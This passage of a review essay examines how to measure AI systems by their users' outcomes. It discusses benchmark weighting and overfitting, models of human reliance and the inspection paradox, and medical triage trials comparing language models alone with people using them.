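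Flexible weights can also make it easier to overfit a benchmark. Developers learn something about a hidden test set each time they see a result, and can end up fitting its quirks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set needed to guard against this can grow exponentially with the number of criteria that users may reweight. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker received feedback only on overall scores, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When it received feedback on separate tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. They do not establish how often such overfitting occurs in ordinary development.

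Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, take their weights from the preferences of 1,500 workers about which tasks AI should take over or assist with. They acknowledge that this omits consumers, students and others. Their more important point is that published weights influence what AI companies work on next. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for a benchmark item is

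social value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

where improvability is how readily a company can raise the score, and noise is how much the score varies by chance. If improvability equals risk aversion times noise, the item should get half the weight its social value would suggest. So even if everyone agreed that emergencies mattered ten times as much, a benchmark meant to guide developers might sensibly give them less weight. A record of what happened to users should not, because a death counts just as much if the skill that would have prevented it is hard to improve.

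The fullest proposal for weighting benchmarks by what people value is H-Bench, from *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026). It uses conjoint analysis, a survey method in which researchers infer how much each feature matters to people from how they evaluate hypothetical combinations, such as a more accurate but slower system. H-Bench turns these preferences into weights on the benchmark's measures, combines the weights of different groups, and updates them as preferences change. The combined score also allows for links between measures. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the developers set all the weights.

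The proposal is theoretical, and one step needs correcting. It calculates how much a person values a measure by adding up the values she gives to its different levels. Such surveys determine those values only up to a constant, so the sum depends on an arbitrary choice. Under a common convention, the values for each measure sum to zero, which would make every measure appear equally unimportant. Using the difference between the values of the best and worst levels instead would avoid this. Waggoner also takes the importance of each group as an input and does not settle who decides it.

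Even if this were fixed, H-Bench would measure something different from the reliance-weighted outcome. Suppose everyone surveyed values emergency accuracy ten times as much as routine accuracy. A simple weighted score for the example's assistant would be (96 + 10 × 70) / 11, or 72.4%. That score would be the same whether people's reliance on the assistant in emergencies was 0.9 or 0.05, and whether their alternative was right 90% or 50% of the time. H-Bench could help people choose a system, but it couldn't show whether they had gained from using it, because it has no term for reliance or for the alternative.

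Disagreement about the stakes may matter less than it seems. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in judging how well systems estimate their own uncertainty. It averages the usefulness of those estimates over a plausible range of decisions, and recommends trying several ranges. Considering a range of stakes also works for the assistant. When emergency reliance is 0.9, the assistant does harm on balance if an emergency has more than about 1.2 times the stakes of a routine question, and hardly anyone would dispute that it does. If emergency reliance is only 0.05, the stakes would have to be more than 22 times as high, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they are.

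## Models of how people choose when to use AI

The figures for people's reliance in the assistant example, 0.5 for routine questions and 0.9 in emergencies, were assumptions. To predict such figures, researchers need a model of how people decide when to use AI. Without one, they can't tell whether a better system will give its users better results.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, start from the usual way of scoring a model. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A conventional test gives each question a fixed weight p(x), so the score is

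Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

In practice, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the mix of questions that people bring to that particular model. Its performance in use is then

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

The human deployment distribution, h(x|f), describes which questions x people ask a model f. It depends on f because the successes and failures people see from a model affect what they use it for. A new model can therefore change users' results both by answering questions differently and by changing which questions people ask.

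If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some others too, it can't score lower than the weaker model under any fixed weighting of the questions. But it can score lower under human weights, which depend on when people choose to use each model.

Vafa and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can't do anything else. The second also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users of the first model see that it can only do arithmetic and use it only for that. Users of the second conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, they get correct answers two-thirds of the time, while users of the first model always do.

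It is less clear whether the second group is worse off. Suppose each group has 100 questions of each kind. The first group gets 100 right answers and has to find the other 200 elsewhere. The second gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and an unanswered question counts as zero, the two groups do equally well. The second group does worse if wrong answers do more harm than that, or if people had a good alternative for calculus.

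Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one dominates the other, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In their proof, people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Nobody behaves like this, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

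### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people form expectations about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs for which a change seemed likely.

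People changed their minds in fairly predictable ways. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether people would revise their estimate, based on the two questions and whether the first answer was right. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that it assigned a higher probability of change to a pair of questions that changed people's estimates than to a pair that didn't 81% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a predictor given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failures than to successes. The average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

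The researchers then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these estimates with the models' performance. They gave a model b points for a right answer and α(1 − b) points for a wrong one, where b is a person's estimated confidence that the answer will be right. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A larger α represents a more cautious user. If a mistake does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should use the model only when her confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

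| Model | Score at 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a much weaker model, goes from last to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to overuse the models when mistakes have serious consequences.

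The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores are between 0.379 and 0.392. They come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and have no standard errors, so the differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold.

The score also measures how well people's expectations match a model's answers, not how well people would do by using it. Dividing by the highest possible total removes most of the credit for making fewer mistakes. Suppose people are 62% confident in every answer from two models, one of which is wrong 10% of the time and the other 60%. At the 99% threshold the models score 0.40 and 0.38, even though the second makes six times as many mistakes. GPT-4's last place therefore suggests, at most, that people were slightly less suspicious of the questions it got wrong. It doesn't show that cautious users would have got more wrong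 answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca.

The researchers also did not observe anyone deciding whether to use these models. Respondents judged an unnamed model after seeing a single answer, and the researchers used BERT to extend those judgments to other questions. Real users see many answers and may learn from them. The eight models are several generations old, so their strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to those of current models.

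The finding that people generalize in predictable ways is more convincing. In a small additional test, respondents saw answers from people and language models without knowing which were which. Their expectations were more accurate for the people than for the models. This makes sense if they assumed that anyone who can answer a hard question can also answer an easier one, which is less true of language models.

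### Later tests of beliefs and behavior

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this explanation more directly in *Human Learning about AI*. In their lab experiments, people judged how hard a task was for AI by how hard it was for humans. They treated failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones as strong evidence of the AI's overall ability. As a result, people can end up using AI for things it can't do after seeing an impressive answer, or avoiding a system that would have helped with harder work after seeing it make a silly mistake. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, people trusted it less when its answers were less like what they would expect from a human, even though the answers were equally uninformative.

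*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a formal model in which people may overestimate or underestimate how much a larger AI improves their chances on a task. In *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, the registered plan for an experiment on delegation, Raux (2024) predicts that people will both overuse and underuse AI, including using it for some tasks on which it may do worse than humans.

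*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the clearest later test of how beliefs affect actual choices. In the study, 240 people made 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting a simulated AI answer it. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After every choice, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

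People carried their expectations over from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If people's estimates had come to fully match the AI's accuracy on the earlier task, those who came to travel planning from the picture questions would have started with expectations 18 to 24 points higher than those who came from grammar, even though the AI's accuracy in travel planning was the same for both groups.

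Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting expectations as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone new to a system can reasonably take good performance on one task as some evidence that the system is good. This experiment, though, set the three accuracies separately, so carrying expectations over was misleading.

Within each task, people learned in the right direction but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 60% of the time and gives that estimate as much weight as four observed answers. Under Bayes' rule, one wrong answer would lower her estimate by 0.6/(4 + 1), or 12 points, to 48%. At half that rate, her estimate would fall only to 54%.

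People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were a better predictor of whether they let it answer than their confidence in their own ability. This supports Vafa and colleagues' assumption that beliefs guide use. But it doesn't imply that people generally rely on AI most when it is weakest, because someone who moved from pictures to grammar would tend to rely on it too much, and someone who moved the other way too little. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

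People respond to an AI's reliability when they can observe it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. Those who saw more errors used it less. This adjustment should raise the reliance-weighted outcome if past errors predict future ones well.

People's predictions about their own AI use are a less reliable guide to their behavior. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people predicted they would use AI with how often they did. The two differed significantly on 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. If the AI nearly always gets such questions right, this extra use would raise its reliance-weighted accuracy but hardly raise the benefit, because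 most people could have thought of a word themselves.

### The inspection paradox

Users can also do worse than a test suggests without misjudging any particular question. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers people who know how good an AI is overall but can't see where it is weak. "Jagged" means the AI can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

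Gans illustrates the problem with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. Someone walking across spends 20% of her time on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

This is called the inspection paradox. The covariance formula also gives the 1.8-meter difference if each span's length is both its weight and its result.

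The pillars of the bridge represent questions that the AI can answer perfectly, and the spans represent the gaps between them. In the main version of the model, the pillars lie at random points along a line, with an average of λ pillars per unit of length. This is a Poisson process, and the average gap X is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, in proportion to their lengths. The average gap around a task is therefore

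E[X²] / E[X] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

which is twice the average gap. This may seem odd, but imagine standing at a random point on the line. Because the pillars are independent of one another, the next one is an average distance of 1/λ ahead, and the previous one is an average of 1/λ behind. The gap you are standing in must then average 2/λ.

For other arrangements, the experienced gap is the average gap times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. This factor is 1 if the gaps are all equal, 1.36 for the bridge and 2 for random pillars.

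Gans calculates the error within a gap by assuming that the correct answer changes along the line like a random walk. The AI estimates answers within a gap by drawing a straight line between the known answers at its two ends. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at the pillars, highest in the middle, and X/6 on average. When pillars are placed at random, the gap a task falls in has an average length of 2/λ, so the average task has an expected squared error of (2/λ)/6, or 1/(3λ).

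### Who should use a jagged system

In Gans's model, using the AI has a payoff of 1 − error/q, and the outside option has a payoff of 0. The tolerance q is the amount of error at which the AI is no better than the outside option, so it is low when mistakes are costly. A "blind" user can't see how large the error is on the task she faces, so she has to use the AI for everything or nothing. She should use it only if

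q ≥ 1/(3λ)

A test that sampled every gap equally would give an average error of 1/(6λ). Based on that result, the AI would seem worth using at half the tolerance that blind users need. If q falls between these two thresholds, a company that relied on the test would adopt a system that made its workers' results worse.

Users who can see the local error avoid this loss. They use the AI only where its expected error is below q and choose the outside option elsewhere. They always gain something on average, because the error is close to zero near the pillars. The following table applies Gans's formulas to the bridge with q = 1.

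| Source of the estimate | Share of tasks done with AI | Average payoff over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Test that samples both kinds of span equally | 100% | +0.17 |
| Blind user who adopts the AI | 100% | −0.13 |
| User who avoids the long spans | 20% | +0.13 |
| User who can see the error at every point | 43% | +0.24 |

The user who can see every error does better than the one who avoids long spans, because the AI is still reliable near the ends of a long span. With random pillars, she gains about 0.34 on average when a blind user breaks even. No real user has such precise information. A user with only a rough indication of reliability, such as a confidence estimate, gets a payoff between those of the blind and fully informed users.

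Making the AI better doesn't necessarily make it less jagged. If doubling the number of pillars shortened the spans to 1 and 4 meters, the average span would be 2.5 meters and the experienced average 3.4, so the ratio would still be 1.36. But the blind user's payoff would rise from −0.13 to +0.43. She benefits because she asks the same questions as before, unlike the users in the calculus example, who start asking questions that the AI gets wrong.

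In practice, people have to learn where an AI is reliable, and Gans shows how this can lead them to use it too little. If people avoid a kind of task because the AI once did it badly, they may never discover that a newer version does it well. The result assumes that people learn nothing about a task from experience with sufficiently different ones. Biswas and colleagues observed that people tend to carry expectations across tasks, which causes errors but could also help them overcome this underuse.

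Convenience can lead people to use AI too much, even when they know its average reliability. Gans considers a worker who weighs the effort she saves against the value of the work to her employer. In the bridge example, the employer loses 0.13 per task when the worker uses the AI blindly, but a worker who values the saved effort at 0.2 would still use it.

### Do benchmarks sample gaps equally?

Gans's claim that benchmarks are too optimistic assumes that they sample every gap equally, whatever its length. Gans reasons that many benchmarks average over a fixed list of subjects or tasks, regardless of how often each comes up in use. But a subject such as chemistry contains many questions that an AI can answer and many gaps between them. If a benchmark's designers chose chemistry questions at random, they would hit the longer gaps more often, just as users do, so the inspection paradox would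 affect the benchmark too. Gans acknowledges that sampling uniformly from all possible tasks would build this effect into the score.

Users may not ask about all topics equally often either. They may ask more about popular topics, on which developers usually have more training data. If a walker spent 80% of her time on the bridge's short spans, the average span she experienced would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 meters, so the engineer's 5 meters would be too pessimistic.

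Many benchmarks also contain unusually difficult questions. Gans describes BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, as a test of rare and difficult cases. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and Gans recommends reporting its results separately because it tests a particular kind of failure. Scores on such tests may well be lower than the accuracy people experience. Gans considers Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) closer to real use because its visitors write the questions.

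The inspection paradox is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that people's experience with AI is worse than benchmarks suggest, let alone by a factor of two. Showing that would require data on where the gaps are and which questions people ask, and the model includes neither. Gans sensibly recommends weighting benchmark results by actual use where possible, and otherwise reporting how much they vary across subjects. Large variation means benchmark scores could differ greatly from people's experience, but it doesn't show whether that experience is better or worse.

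### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

After seeing the AI's answer, a person still has to decide whether to follow it. An invented example shows how Guo and colleagues calculate her losses by comparing her with their ideal decision-maker.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 familiar questions and 30% of the 50 unusual ones.

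| Decision-maker | Follows AI on familiar questions | Follows AI on unusual questions | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows her own judgment | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Actual person | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 70 times | 50 | 20 | 72 |

The best fixed policy is to always follow the AI, which gives 60 right answers. Judging each case separately could raise this to at most 80, a gain of 20. The actual person gets only 60, so she does no better by choosing case by case than by always following the AI.

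Some of her loss comes from following the AI 70 times instead of 50. Even an ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 70 times would get only 72 right, so this costs 8 right answers. The other 12 are lost because she follows it on the wrong 70 questions. Guo and colleagues define these losses as

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

where R is the ideal result, Rᵐ is the ideal result at the person's own level of reliance, B is her actual result, and Δ is the most that judging case by case can add to the best fixed policy. Here the reliance loss is 8/20, or 40%, and the discrimination loss is 12/20, or 60%.

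The ideal level of reliance doesn't guarantee good results. If the person followed the AI on 50 questions chosen at random, her reliance loss would be zero, but she would get only 50 right. She could get 10 more right by always following the AI, or 30 more by learning to recognize the unusual questions. A reliance loss of zero means only that an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI equally often, so someone with no reliance loss might still improve by relying on it more or less.

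An average benchmark score can help someone decide whether to rely on an AI in general, but not which of its answers to trust. The user in the calculus example needed to know which kinds of mathematics the model could do. Gans's blind user likewise knew the average and lacked only local information about the AI's reliability.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from earlier experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the advice too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

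Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their judgments, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI could do better together. Telling participants the AI's accuracy reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting the words behind its predictions did, but reliance loss was similar in both cases.

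In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people predict first may bring their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognize bad advice.

The size of the discrimination losses is uncertain. Detailed cases, such as hotel reviews, rarely repeat, so the data don't show how often the AI would be right on identical cases. The main calculations treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and makes real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

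Their framework doesn't easily fit someone who combines the AI's answer with her own. It also doesn't cover the decision whether to consult the AI. If people turn to a chatbot only when they are frightened or short of time, an experiment that gives everyone advice on the same questions will miss that choice.

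## Experiments comparing AI alone with people using it

Researchers can give the same problems to an AI alone, to people who use it and to people who don't. The results show whether the AI helps people and how far their scores with it fall short of the AI's own. If people answer 50% of the problems correctly by themselves, the AI alone answers 80% and people using it answer 70%, the AI has raised their score by 20 points, but they still score 10 points lower than the AI alone. Several of the most informative experiments of this kind concern medical advice.

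### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK what they would do about described symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

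The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. They got credit for the conditions if they named at least one on the doctors' list.

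The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with AI, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

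The 60-point drop in naming conditions probably overstates the loss. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. Comparing choices of a level of care is fairer because each answer had to be one of five options. That drop averaged about 13 points and wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3.

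### Where the conversation lost the answer

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the information disappeared.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

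Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when the models had the whole scenario. Participants included a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than one came up in conversation, so they left it out after about half or more of the conversations that mentioned one. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

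The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words, mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. The first person probably didn't know that this detail mattered, but a doctor would have asked about it.

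The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and corrected the model.

Participants were poor at recognizing the right condition even when the model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants did barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This resembles what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, and telling people to trust the model more would not have fixed it.

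People may drop good suggestions from AI because more accurate answers can be harder to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated several models' answers to patients' questions and gave all the models similarly favorable ratings. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this evidence is only suggestive.

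### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues examined whether either of two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, on the same conditions as their scenarios. In all ten scenarios, each model's score on these questions was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions. The score was also higher than their success rate at choosing the level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

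The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a buyer couldn't reliably estimate those results by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Some of this variation may be noise, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed).

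The researchers then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in plain language. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the human participants did. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

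The simulation also did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing the level of care, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give little reason to substitute simulated patients for real people.

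*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides patients through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, the chatbot had the right flowchart among its top three choices 95.29% of the time and followed the charts correctly 99.10% of the time. These results show that the software works when it gets the information it needs. Real patients may not supply that information, and the simulation can't measure how often they would.

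### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since these models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. To improve people's results, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its answers more clearly.

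Missing information still reduces the accuracy of more recent models. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested the two models on patients with low back pain. Both generally did better with structured clinical information than with only the patient's main complaint, particularly at making a preliminary diagnosis. A chatbot might therefore do better if it asked for more of that information before giving advice.

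Models also make serious errors when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

Neither of these comparisons included people using the models, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. A much larger trial may help. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. According to Veeva's clinical trial listing, it compares people using DeepSeek with the model alone, doctors, and people using a search engine. The researchers do not appear to have published results yet.

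There is more evidence about people with medical training, and much of it is favorable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed difficult cases with or without a language model. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. These students may have gained so much, while Bean and colleagues' participants gained nothing, because they knew how to describe a case and interpret the answer. Another possible reason is that students could rarely solve these cases unaided.

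*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials with physicians. In the earliest, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. In the last two trials, physicians working with AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone. Meta-analyses from 2026 find that clinicians do better with language models on average, but *AI Consilium* warns that the size of the effect varies and that publication bias is a substantial risk.

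AI help can make people more accurate on average and still lead them to rely on it too much, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates. In that study, 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. They did not know beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong.

Older research outside medicine is consistent with these results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One plausible reason is that someone who knows more than the AI can more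 easily tell when it is wrong. Combining people and AI also worked better for tasks that involved creating something than for those that involved choosing between options.

If that pattern still holds, better AI will often help its users while widening the gap between them and the AI alone. If the AI in the opening example improved from 80% to 90% and the person using it from 70% to 75%, she would do better than before, but the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 15. The recent trials suggest that clinicians now benefit more from AI, but they don't show that clinicians have caught up with the AI alone. It isn't yet clear whether the general public benefits more than before or has caught up.

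### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it could triage, or judge how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, with and without objective data such as lab results and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, for a total of 960 responses.

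Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer, and on these the system did best at intermediate levels of urgency.

| Correct recommendation | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

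The 51.6% in the last row, which attracted the most attention, comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misjudges half of all emergencies. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood, accounted for the other 5. A peer reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the results, so the 960 tests weren't really separate.

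After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more textbook cases: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The system recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Across all six emergency scenarios, the error rate was 33 out of 192, or 17%, though the later tests may have involved an updated version of the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on one asthma case.

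The system's confidence would not have helped users spot these errors. On average, the system reported 79.3% confidence when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Once the researchers adjusted for how hard each vignette was, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

The mix of cases also affects the overall score. The system was right in 66.2% of the responses with a single correct answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of real questions concern problems that need no care, 20% can wait weeks, 8% need a doctor within two days and 2% are emergencies. The system would then be right only about 50% of the time. Nearly all its errors would overstate the urgency, and about 1 answer in 100 would send someone with an emergency to the wrong place. The harm depends on the kind of error, since an unnecessary appointment is far less serious than an untreated asthma attack.

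#### The reply on answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that nobody uses a health chatbot the way the study did. Its prompts told the system to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the study did not reflect typical use, according to Pulse, a medical news outlet.

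Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the objection by running five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 17 scenarios of their own. The models answered some prompts under exam-style rules (1,275 trials) and others as ordinary messages from a patient, with no restrictions (850 trials). In the matched comparison, accuracy was 63.6% under exam rules and 70.1% without them. Every model handled ketoacidosis correctly in all of these trials.

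A further experiment isolated the effect of answering with a letter. The researchers gave the models the same description of an asthma attack and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer, with 25 trials in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 trials with letters and in all 25 without them. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 6 trials with letters and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both did so in all 25 without them. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. So for some models, having to choose a letter can make their advice look much worse than it is.

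The evidence about blocked follow-up questions is much weaker. When the researchers changed one rule at a time in the asthma case, only the choice of letters had a large effect. They may be right that conversation helps, but they didn't show it, because every test consisted of a single message and no model could ask a question and get a reply.

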